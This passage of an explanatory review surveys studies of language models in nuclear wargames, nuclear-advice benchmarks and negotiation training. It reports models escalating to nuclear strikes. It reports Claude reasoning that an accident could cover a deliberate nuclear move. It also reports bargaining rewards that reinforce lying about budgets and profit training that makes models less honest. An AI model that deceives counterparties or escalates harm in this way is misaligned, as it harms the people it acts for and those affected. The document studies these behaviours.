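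The models' private reasoning is better evidence. After an accident, Claude noted that the opponent did not know it was one and that this could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Such reasoning requires keeping track of the opponent's false beliefs. The instructions encouraged some of this thinking by having the models assess the opponent's credibility every turn and by describing one of the two leaders, in his biography, as cunning and unpredictable. But the instructions don't explain why the models differed, since all three played both leaders. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 never.

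Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are hard to judge without a simple benchmark, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. A quiet conventional war is also easy to forecast, because most of its options are close together on the scale.

The models' forecasts were worst when accuracy mattered most. Close to victory on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and predicted a nuclear test (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities (850) and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before a nuclear attack, and one of those times it had noted that the threats might be hiding a real strike. The models described an opponent's past behavior well but were slow to see that the deadline had changed the opponent's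 incentives.

### Asking the same question five times

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so models are more likely to influence those decisions as advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models as advisers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, with 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

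In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening a nuclear strike, or carrying one out. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 recommended one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never recommended it.

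The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the models advised, averaging 31% across models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small sample that the researchers read, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They raised the nuclear share significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

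All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt, the chance of five identical answers would be

0.85^5 ≈ 0.44

which is close to the observed figure. But such a model would give at least four identical answers on about 84% of prompts, and the real share was 67%. The models must therefore have been firm on some prompts and close to undecided on others.

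| Escalation prompts | All five answers agree | Answers include both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

On about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time. A minister who asks only once would have no hint that the next answer might be different. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more consistent without making them better. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

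The fixed list of options also affects the results. When Jensen and colleagues offered "None of the above" on a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, but the original list only let models choose to cooperate or not.

### Why the results do not form a trend

It is hard to infer a change over time from Rivera and colleagues' wargames and Payne's tournament, because the two studies used different countries, aims, action lists and scores. Payne's games also had only two players, and territory went to the side that escalated further. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* nevertheless compares the two studies and concludes that little seems to have changed in two years despite better models.

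GPT-5.2's results in the two 2026 studies show how much the design matters. It reached the level of nuclear use or higher in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest could come from the scenarios, the opponent or the scoring, and the two studies don't separate these causes.

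Measuring a trend requires testing old and new models in the same way. Rivera and colleagues tested successive OpenAI models only up to GPT-4, and Lamparth and colleagues only up to GPT-4o. Jensen and colleagues tested one model from each developer, all fairly recent. The broadest comparison is by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely.

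Even a perfect rerun would not settle whether models have become better strategists, because researchers have not agreed on the right answers. Rivera and colleagues count escalation, Lamparth and colleagues measure how closely models resemble experts, and Jensen and colleagues have neither an answer key nor human answers to compare with. Elbaum and Panter point out that the wargame they reran does not measure whether a country achieves its aims. A fall in escalation from one generation to the next could mean wiser advice or only more cautious training, just as a change in cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma can reflect a change in aims rather than skill.

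Narrower military questions can have right answers. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes multiple-choice questions from records of an online wargame, including 420 about opponents. Some ask whether a player tends to take risks, and others describe a player's tendencies and ask for the likely next move.

| | Score on questions about opponents |
|---|---|
| Professional-level players | 85.7 |
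| Elite players | 85.5 |
| Ordinary players | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9 |

The reasoning model R1 scored only 3.2 points higher than the chat model V3, and both were far behind ordinary players. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the frontier in late 2026. Running the same questions on current models would measure progress, but only in part of the skill, because predicting a rival's next move is easier to mark than deciding whether to threaten war.

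### Whether richer reasoning is progress

Payne's case for progress rests mainly on the models' reasoning. They wrote about 780,000 words over the tournament, much of it about credibility, bluffing and what the other side believed. By contrast, in one example from 2024, GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, ordered a full nuclear attack because a rival had acquired nuclear weapons. The passage of its explanation that Rivera and colleagues print does not mention retaliation. GPT-5.2, behind on the last turn of a game with a deadline, wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous and could invite retaliation, but that the alternative was certain defeat. It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

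The models' reasoning may also have guided their choices. Each model had to write its assessment and forecast before it acted, so these could not be justifications invented afterwards. Claude explained why it would threaten cities but not destroy them, and it never went beyond that threat in 14 games. But in several open-ended games, GPT-5.2 correctly recognized that rivals were exploiting its restraint and did not change its behavior. Payne also asked for far more analysis than Rivera and colleagues, who wanted fewer than 250 words a turn, so some of the added detail in the reasoning comes from the experimental setup.

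Winning is weaker evidence, because it depends on the scoring rule. Payne's rule moves territory towards the side that escalates further, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' escalation scores. It also rewards crossing the nuclear threshold. Suppose one side threatens to destroy cities (850) while the other fights a conventional war (80). Before either side has used a nuclear weapon, the threat counts as only 350, so the gap is 270. Afterwards the threat counts in full, and the gap is 770. The models did not see these numbers, but they could watch the territory change after each turn. Under this rule a concession usually loses ground, which may be one reason no model made any.

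The deadline also matters because a nuclear strike on the last turn of Payne's game, like defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, leaves the opponent no chance to retaliate. GPT-5.2's late attacks were therefore good play under the game's rules, and they may show that it understood the deadline better than its opponents did. A real government that launched such a strike would still face retaliation.

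The verdict would be reversed if both sides lost as soon as either reached the level of nuclear use. Only one of the 21 games would then have ended without a defeat. In that game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne calls the game a stalemate produced by mutual passivity.

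## Experiments that change only reasoning or training

Even when old and new models are given the same test, they differ in size, training data, training method and amount of reasoning. Researchers can narrow down the cause of a gain by changing only how much one model reasons or what it is trained on.

### Switching reasoning on and off

In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model play three games with each other in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that they value differently. In Clean Up, two players must make their grids of objects match, but each sees only their own grid. In Air Balloon Survival, they must agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit.

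The score is the share of games a model finishes within the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its results. A model that finishes 80% of its games with an average quality of 75 out of 100 scores 60. The scores in the table are averages over all games and languages.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
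| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 cost almost four times as much to run. The Qwen and Llama rows isolate the effect of reasoning less well, because each compares two separately trained versions of a model. The reasoning version of Llama was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and about a third of its reasoning passages got stuck repeating themselves. Reasoning did little for Nemotron, the smallest model here, whereas PieArena's planning software helped weaker models most. In the German version of Deal or No Deal, Nemotron failed every game with reasoning on because it wrote its proposals in English.

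Reasoning raised GPT-5's English score in Deal or No Deal from 32.3 to 87.9. The gain looks mostly like better judgement, because nearly all the models followed the rules in most matches of that game, with or without reasoning. Claude 4 gained only about 4 points in Deal or No Deal but 58 in Air Balloon Survival, where players may have to weigh up 35 items at once. The benefit of reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the game.

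All three games reward results that are good for both players. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning helps a pair of models create value, but not that a reasoning model would take more from an opponent that doesn't reason.

The amount of reasoning matters too, although in GENSTRAT's test of thinking budgets Shadarevian and colleagues found a significant gain for only one model in four. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a team task in which the players have different information. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and 59.7% with no limit. The small budget mainly helped teams act in time, as timeouts fell from 75 to 41 while wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Wrong actions fell only with no limit, to at most 36, since the team never acted in 51 of the 87 failed episodes.

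Reasoning may also help models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared low and high reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a task with no opponent. More reasoning cut the model's losses by 10.9 percentage points when it drew conclusions from evidence, but by only 3.0 points when it gathered the evidence, even though it used more tokens for gathering. A similar weakness could explain why models experimented so little in Earthborne Rangers. In a negotiation, it would mean that reasoning helps a model more with interpreting offers than with finding out what the other side wants.

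### How a bargaining reward works

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from another model. Suppose the buyer's budget B is 50 and the seller's cost C is 30. Training then works as follows:

1. The buyer and seller negotiate until they agree, one of them quits or they run out of turns.
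2. A program computes the buyer's reward. A deal at price P earns (B − P) / |B − C|, so a price of 35 earns 15/20 = 0.75 and a price of 45 earns 0.25. No deal earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends and it gets −1.
3. The buyer repeats the same negotiation several times, and the program measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. Rewards of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 average 0.25, and the four attempts get about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8.
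4. The program adjusts the model so that what it wrote in the above-average attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the below-average attempts becomes less likely.

This procedure can favour bluffing because the reward depends only on the outcome. If the buyer lies about its budget and gets a low price, training reinforces the lie along with everything else the buyer wrote.

It can also favour refusing good deals. If the seller offers 40, accepting earns 0.5. Holding out for 32 earns 0.9 if the seller agrees. Assuming that failure means no deal, holding out earns more on average if it works more than 56% of the time (0.5/0.9). A model trained against sellers who usually give in will learn to refuse offers that its user would have been glad to accept.

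Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer that went through such a phase. Before training, it opened with offers close to its full budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open very low, and for the next eight or so its negotiations often ended in deadlock. It then learned to concede and persuade, and by the end captured more surplus than models over ten times its size. It also did well against sellers that were stronger and more hostile than those it had trained with.

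*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how training a model for profit affects its honesty. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded for profit became a stronger bargainer but a less honest one. Models without this training also misled each other, but gained little from it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 70% of the surplus even though the seller was told both sides' limits and the buyer only its own. Buyers and sellers who were told the other side's limit tended to make softer opening offers and concede more than those who weren't.

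Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and lowered their combined gains, which in this game are lost only when negotiations fail. Two people who each pay for a tougher agent could therefore gain less in total.

A reward based on price also leaves out some of what buyers want. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to choose the better of two negotiations. They built a score that combined the buyer's surplus with how far the buyer had talked the price down and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit alone (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). People gave slightly more weight to getting the right item than to the surplus, so a model trained only on price could learn to buy a cheap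 item that its user doesn't want.

### When training cancels itself out

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with small models trained to negotiate. Five frontier models first played each other in 15,000 negotiations over the price of one item. The table shows the average share of the surplus each model took when a profitable deal was possible, counting failed negotiations as zero.

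| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the others to close the deal. In these negotiations every model broke its price limit less than 1% of the time, so the differences come from judgement rather than from how well the models followed their limits. But o3 also pushed weaker models into mistakes. When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations.

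The two best models reason before answering, but so does Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer. The five models differ in many other ways, so the tournament can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, and then did reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. These are some of their results against GPT-4.1:

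| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of surplus when it made a deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: deals when a profitable one was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller: loss-making deals when no profitable one was possible | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the 14B seller refuse too many good deals. It completed a sale in only 49.3% of negotiations and, when it did sell, took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range. Counting failures as zero, it therefore averaged at most 34% of the surplus (0.68 × 49.3%). The untrained model took a smaller share per sale, 39.4%, but sold in 97.3% of negotiations and averaged 38%, so the trained model lost more from failed deals than it gained from better prices.

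Reinforcement learning undid both the harm and the benefit, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to their reward. The reward was zero for both walking away and making a loss-making deal, and positive for any profitable deal, so training did little to discourage the model from accepting bad offers. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, the 8B seller made loss-making deals 6.5% of the time, more than before training. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a reward that penalizes the buyer for exceeding its budget.

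After both stages, the 8B buyer got a smaller share than any of the five frontier models, although the 8B buyer and the frontier models had faced different opponents. Reinforcement learning can thus fail to improve a model's bargaining, and the cause may be the reward more than the model's ability to learn.

### The same training at four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms as the seller. The seller received a reward between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and −0.3 for no deal. Formatting errors and long negotiations reduced the reward slightly.

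The sellers trained against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also held one kind of deal, used-car sales, out of training. They ran the whole experiment twice, first at a standard learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and then at three times that rate with about half as many steps.

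| Parameters (billions) | Untrained score | Gain at standard rate | Gain at tripled rate | Gain on car sales, standard rate | Gain on car sales, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 | +0.006 | +0.059 |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 | −0.003 | +0.042 |
| 12 | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| 31 | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 | +0.008 | +0.006 |

Larger models gained more at the standard rate, but the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most at the tripled rate, so the apparent link between size and gain depends on the rate used. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and each version was trained only once.

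The larger models improved almost entirely through better judgement. Before training, the 12B and 31B models already closed every deal and made almost no formatting errors, so they could improve only by getting better terms. At the standard rate, though, about nine-tenths of their gain came out of the buyer's share rather than from new value. At the tripled rate, about half of the gain was new value.

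The gains carried over to the new buyers, but the evidence from car sales is weak. Only two of the eight gains there are statistically distinguishable from zero, and with 128 negotiations per seller the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Training can also teach a model to exploit a particular kind of opponent. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate, its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but fell slightly against Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6-Terra comes from the same family as the buyers used in training. Averaging the scores against both buyers would have made the change look like general progress. In its failed negotiations, the model mostly repeated counteroffers without conceding.

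The trained 12B seller scored 0.601, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role. But the untrained 12B model already scored as well as those two, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training matters relative to a frontier model's general ability.

### Self-play and transfer to other games

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Chess engines have become superhuman this way. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied self-play to language models in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It reports that this improved the models' reasoning more broadly, whereas training against a fixed opponent failed because the models learned to beat that opponent's strategy.

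*Stratagem* (2026) is more skeptical of ordinary self-play, because rewarding wins reinforces a trick that works in only one game as much as a general method such as listing the cases and computing expected values. It proposes giving extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning is abstract and develops during play.

Much of this research is about whether games make models better at mathematics or programming. For strategic advice, it matters more whether training in one game improves play in a very different one, and the bargaining studies test this only in a limited way. Liu (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, found that a trained seller coped well with new budgets and new styles of buyer, and Tabacof and Joglekar changed the buyers and the product. In both studies the model was still bargaining as a seller, so neither shows that the training would improve its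 poker or its handling of a crisis.

Self-play may also work less well when both sides can lose. A tougher opponent forces a model to play better in a game like poker, but two negotiators that keep getting tougher may stop reaching deals. This is consistent with what Miceli-Barone and colleagues found when they trained both sides together.

### What more thinking time buys

A model can also use extra computing power by trying a problem several times and keeping the best answer. Suppose one player makes ten independent attempts and another, equally skilled, makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins 10/11 of the time. In the Elo formula, an expected score of 10/11 corresponds to a lead of 400 points. More generally, the best of n attempts leads the best of m by

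400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used this figure to judge whether AI agents learn from their own earlier work. They gave four agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems in programming, optimisation and machine-learning research. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so building on earlier work beat starting afresh. At the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that when results were pooled across problems. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

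By contrast, the best human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days gained more from each doubling of their time. In one contest that Liu, Mang and colleagues recreated, the ten best people eventually overtook both agents tested, whose progress had levelled off.

None of these problems involves an opponent, and a program scores every attempt, so an agent always knows which attempt is best. A negotiator usually gets one attempt, and an adviser can draft ten plans but needs some way to tell which is best before anyone acts on it. So extra attempts would probably be worth less in strategy than the 400-point figure suggests.

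### How much progress comes from reasoning

None of these experiments shows what percentage of the progress between generations came from reasoning training. GPT-5's 31-point gain in the experiment by Hakimov and colleagues measures the effect of switching off reasoning in a model trained to use it. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored 61.1, slightly below the 62.4 scored by DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that also had its reasoning off. GPT-5's advantage in these games may come almost entirely from reasoning. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have come to depend on reasoning and do worse without it than an ordinary chat model of similar quality would. In that case, the 31 points would overstate how much reasoning has added since the chat models.

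A fixed share may not exist, because the effects of size and training depend on each other. In Tabacof and Joglekar's results at the standard learning rate, the largest model with training scores 0.198 higher than the smallest model without it. Size alone adds 0.120, and training the smallest model adds 0.002. The remaining 0.076 appears only when a model is both large and trained, so it can't be credited to either change alone. At the tripled learning rate, this joint part shrinks to about 0.043.

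The same dependence makes it risky to predict the largest models' results from small ones. Frontier models have already had extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so more bargaining practice might add less than it did for Gemma. It might also teach them more general methods. Faults in small models can also disappear with size. When trained with the reward that led Bergemann and colleagues' 8B seller into loss-making deals, the 14B model made such deals at most 0.25% of the time.

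## Better judgement or fewer mistakes

Training and thinking time can both raise a model's score, but most studies report a single number that combines gains from better choices with gains from breaking fewer rules and making fewer arithmetic mistakes.

### Four things a higher score can reflect

Suppose a model has to sell a machine that cost 60. Its average result could improve in four ways.

| What improves | Example of a failure | How researchers can measure it |
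|---|---|---|
| Valid output | The software can't read the model's offer | Share of outputs the software accepts |
| Limits and sums | The model sells for 55, or miscalculates what a contract is worth | Deals worse than walking away, errors in reported payoffs |
| Choices among valid options | It accepts 65 from a buyer who would have paid 80 | Regret, share of the surplus |
| Adaptation to the opponent | It overlooks that this buyer always gives way in the last round | Change in results as the model learns about the opponent |

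Improvements in valid output and in limits and sums are compliance gains. Improvements in choices and adaptation are judgement gains.

A model can negotiate well and still make many formatting mistakes. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues required each side to record the final deal in a fixed format. In negotiations over several terms, Claude Opus 4.5 got the format right only 55% of the time, yet it had the highest rating of the 13 models. Often its mistake was to add comments to an otherwise correct record. The software could repair such records, so the errors did Claude little harm, but stricter software would have counted many of the same negotiations as failures.

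Arithmetic mistakes and poor judgement are hard to separate, because a negotiator who miscalculates what contracts are worth may also pick the wrong one. In 3,270 deals, Zhu and colleagues found no significant link between calculating one's own payoff more accurately than the opponent and getting a larger share of the surplus (p = 0.96). But their analysis controls for which models were playing. GPT-5 almost always calculated its payoff correctly and GPT-4.1 almost never did, so the controls absorb most of the difference between them. The improvement in accuracy between generations could therefore still have helped.

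### Splitting a gain into two parts

A simple formula separates compliance from judgement. Let v be the share of attempts that are valid, q the average score of the valid attempts, and f the score for an invalid one. Then

score = vq + (1 − v)f

If f is the same for an old model and a new one, the difference between their scores is

Δv × mean(q − f) + mean(v) × Δq

where Δ means the new model's figure minus the old one's, and each mean is the average of the two models' figures. The first term is the compliance gain and the second is the judgement gain.

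For illustration, suppose v rises from 0.60 to 0.99, q rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and an invalid attempt scores 0.

- The old model scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300.
- The new model scores 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, a gain of 0.294.
- The compliance gain is 0.39 × 0.55 = 0.2145.
- The judgement gain is 0.795 × 0.10 = 0.0795.

Compliance therefore accounts for about 73% of the improvement, and better choices account for the rest. Better choices help more when the model completes more attempts, so part of the improvement comes from the two changes together. The formula uses averages to account for this joint part. Compliance's share would be 66% if the joint part were credited entirely to judgement, and 80% if it were credited entirely to compliance.

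The penalty for an invalid attempt matters more. The next table keeps the same two models and changes only f.

| Score for an invalid attempt | Total gain | Share due to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.684 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.294 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.138 | 42% |

All three kinds of penalty exist in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave their buyer −1 for breaking the format, a forfeited chess game scores 0, and some harnesses substitute a legal move that may turn out reasonably well. The compliance share therefore depends on both the models and the harness, so a percentage from one test doesn't carry over to another.

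The formula can also understate an improvement in judgement. A weak chess model that forfeits early never reaches a difficult endgame, so its q comes mostly from easy positions. A successor that survives longer also plays hard positions, so its q may barely rise even if it would play every position better than the weak model.

### How small error rates add up

In a long game, a small change in the error rate per move can decide most results. If an illegal move forfeits the game and each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of surviving 40 moves is p^40:

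- 0.95^40 ≈ 0.13
- 0.995^40 ≈ 0.82

Increasing the share of moves that are legal by 4.5 percentage points thus raises the share of games that reach move 40 from 13% to 82%. A model could gain hundreds of rating points this way without getting better at choosing among legal moves.

Suppose a model makes legal moves 95% of the time and gets a second attempt after each illegal one. If the two attempts were independent, both would fail on about one move in 400, and the model would survive 40 moves about 90% of the time. A model that has misread the board will probably repeat its mistake, so the true figure lies between 13%, the rate without retries, and 90%. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, scores valid moves separately from correct puzzle solutions. In its tests with ten attempts, a model fails on validity only if all ten are invalid. A model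 that gave a valid move half the time would therefore score 99.9% on validity if its attempts were independent.

Compounding hardly matters in GENSTRAT, because under Shadarevian and colleagues' rules a model that gives an unreadable answer loses one decision instead of the game. Even the model that did this most often would lose a decision this way in only about 3% of ten-move deals.

### Negotiations scored beyond the deal rate

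*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that shows where a negotiator loses value. Each model haggles over a price with a program. The researchers know the program's price limit, urgency and toughness, but the model has to infer them. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words without influencing them. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of these no price could satisfy both sides.

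The table covers the negotiations where a deal was possible. The last column is the product of the other two, so it has the same form as vq with f = 0.

| | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
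| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed the most deals but took a much smaller share than Claude Opus 4.6. The simple program, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, did twice as well as GPT-4o mini.

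By this formula, about 55% of the improvement from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 comes from closing more deals and 45% from getting better terms. The whole improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 comes from better terms. GPT-4o mini committed no serious rule violations in its 1,800 negotiations, so it must have missed nearly half of the possible deals because of how it bargained. Most of the gain from closing more deals is therefore also a gain in judgement. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the newer models ran at their highest reasoning settings where they had them, so the gap is a poor measure of progress between flagship models.

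Haggling over a single price takes little arithmetic, but in a commercial version of the test, models also had to calculate their profit from resale values, costs and quantities. GPT-4o mini walked away from 66% of those negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. Zhang and colleagues then chained negotiations into sessions with a running cash balance. The five strongest models avoided bankruptcy in every session and finished with average balances of $380 to $443, while GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Losses from poor deals can compound, as illegal moves do, although the number of sessions was small.

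TERMS-Bench also tests adaptation, and even the strong models did badly at it. Their estimates of the program's hidden traits did not become more accurate over ten rounds. All 13 models' shares of the surplus were lower, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the program's messages gave honest hints about its attitude than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues think that the models conceded too much to a friendly tone and reacted badly to pressure.

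To find out why models fell short of the best possible play against this program, the researchers had each model play the same negotiations with no extra information, with the correct probabilities for the program's traits, and with the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.7, knowing the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, while knowing the traits closed all of it. For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap remained even when it knew the traits. The stronger model's judgement is better in that it can act on what it knows for certain, but it gains little from knowing what is likely.

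### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder use of information. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities and advice to demand something in return for every concession. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition. In the table, 0 is a side's walk-away value and 1 is its ideal outcome.

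| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the seller's loss could be due to chance, but a substantial gain for the seller is very unlikely. The averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows to about 0.07. Deal rates were noisy, though, since only 5% of negotiations failed in a second run with neither side informed.

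The models understood the lists of the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract each negotiator's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, the informed buyers' beliefs scored above 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy. Informed buyers could simply copy the priorities from their prompts, but uninformed models also beat chance by inferring them from the conversation.

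The sellers then failed to trade on this information. A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior offers it in exchange for a higher price. The sellers' offers moved towards the buyer's inferred preferences but usually gained them nothing on their own priorities. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price when the buyer made the concession instead. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how important price was to either side, which is the same anchoring that Ríos and colleagues found in simpler bargaining.

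Making the models plan their trades did not help. In a second experiment, both sides had to name a term to concede and a term to demand before every offer. Among informed pairs, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the best available combinations. In one negotiation, the two sides made offers that each made sense alone but cancelled out. The buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories to bring the allowance back to $5,000.

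The information did help the models find agreements that suited both sides, since deals in which both had the lists created more joint value than deals in which neither did. But the models lacked the ability, or perhaps the inclination, to use it to claim more of that value for themselves. The prompts may have encouraged them to give way, because they included the statements that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above their walk-away value was better than none. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the uninformed buyer also benefited from the seller's information.

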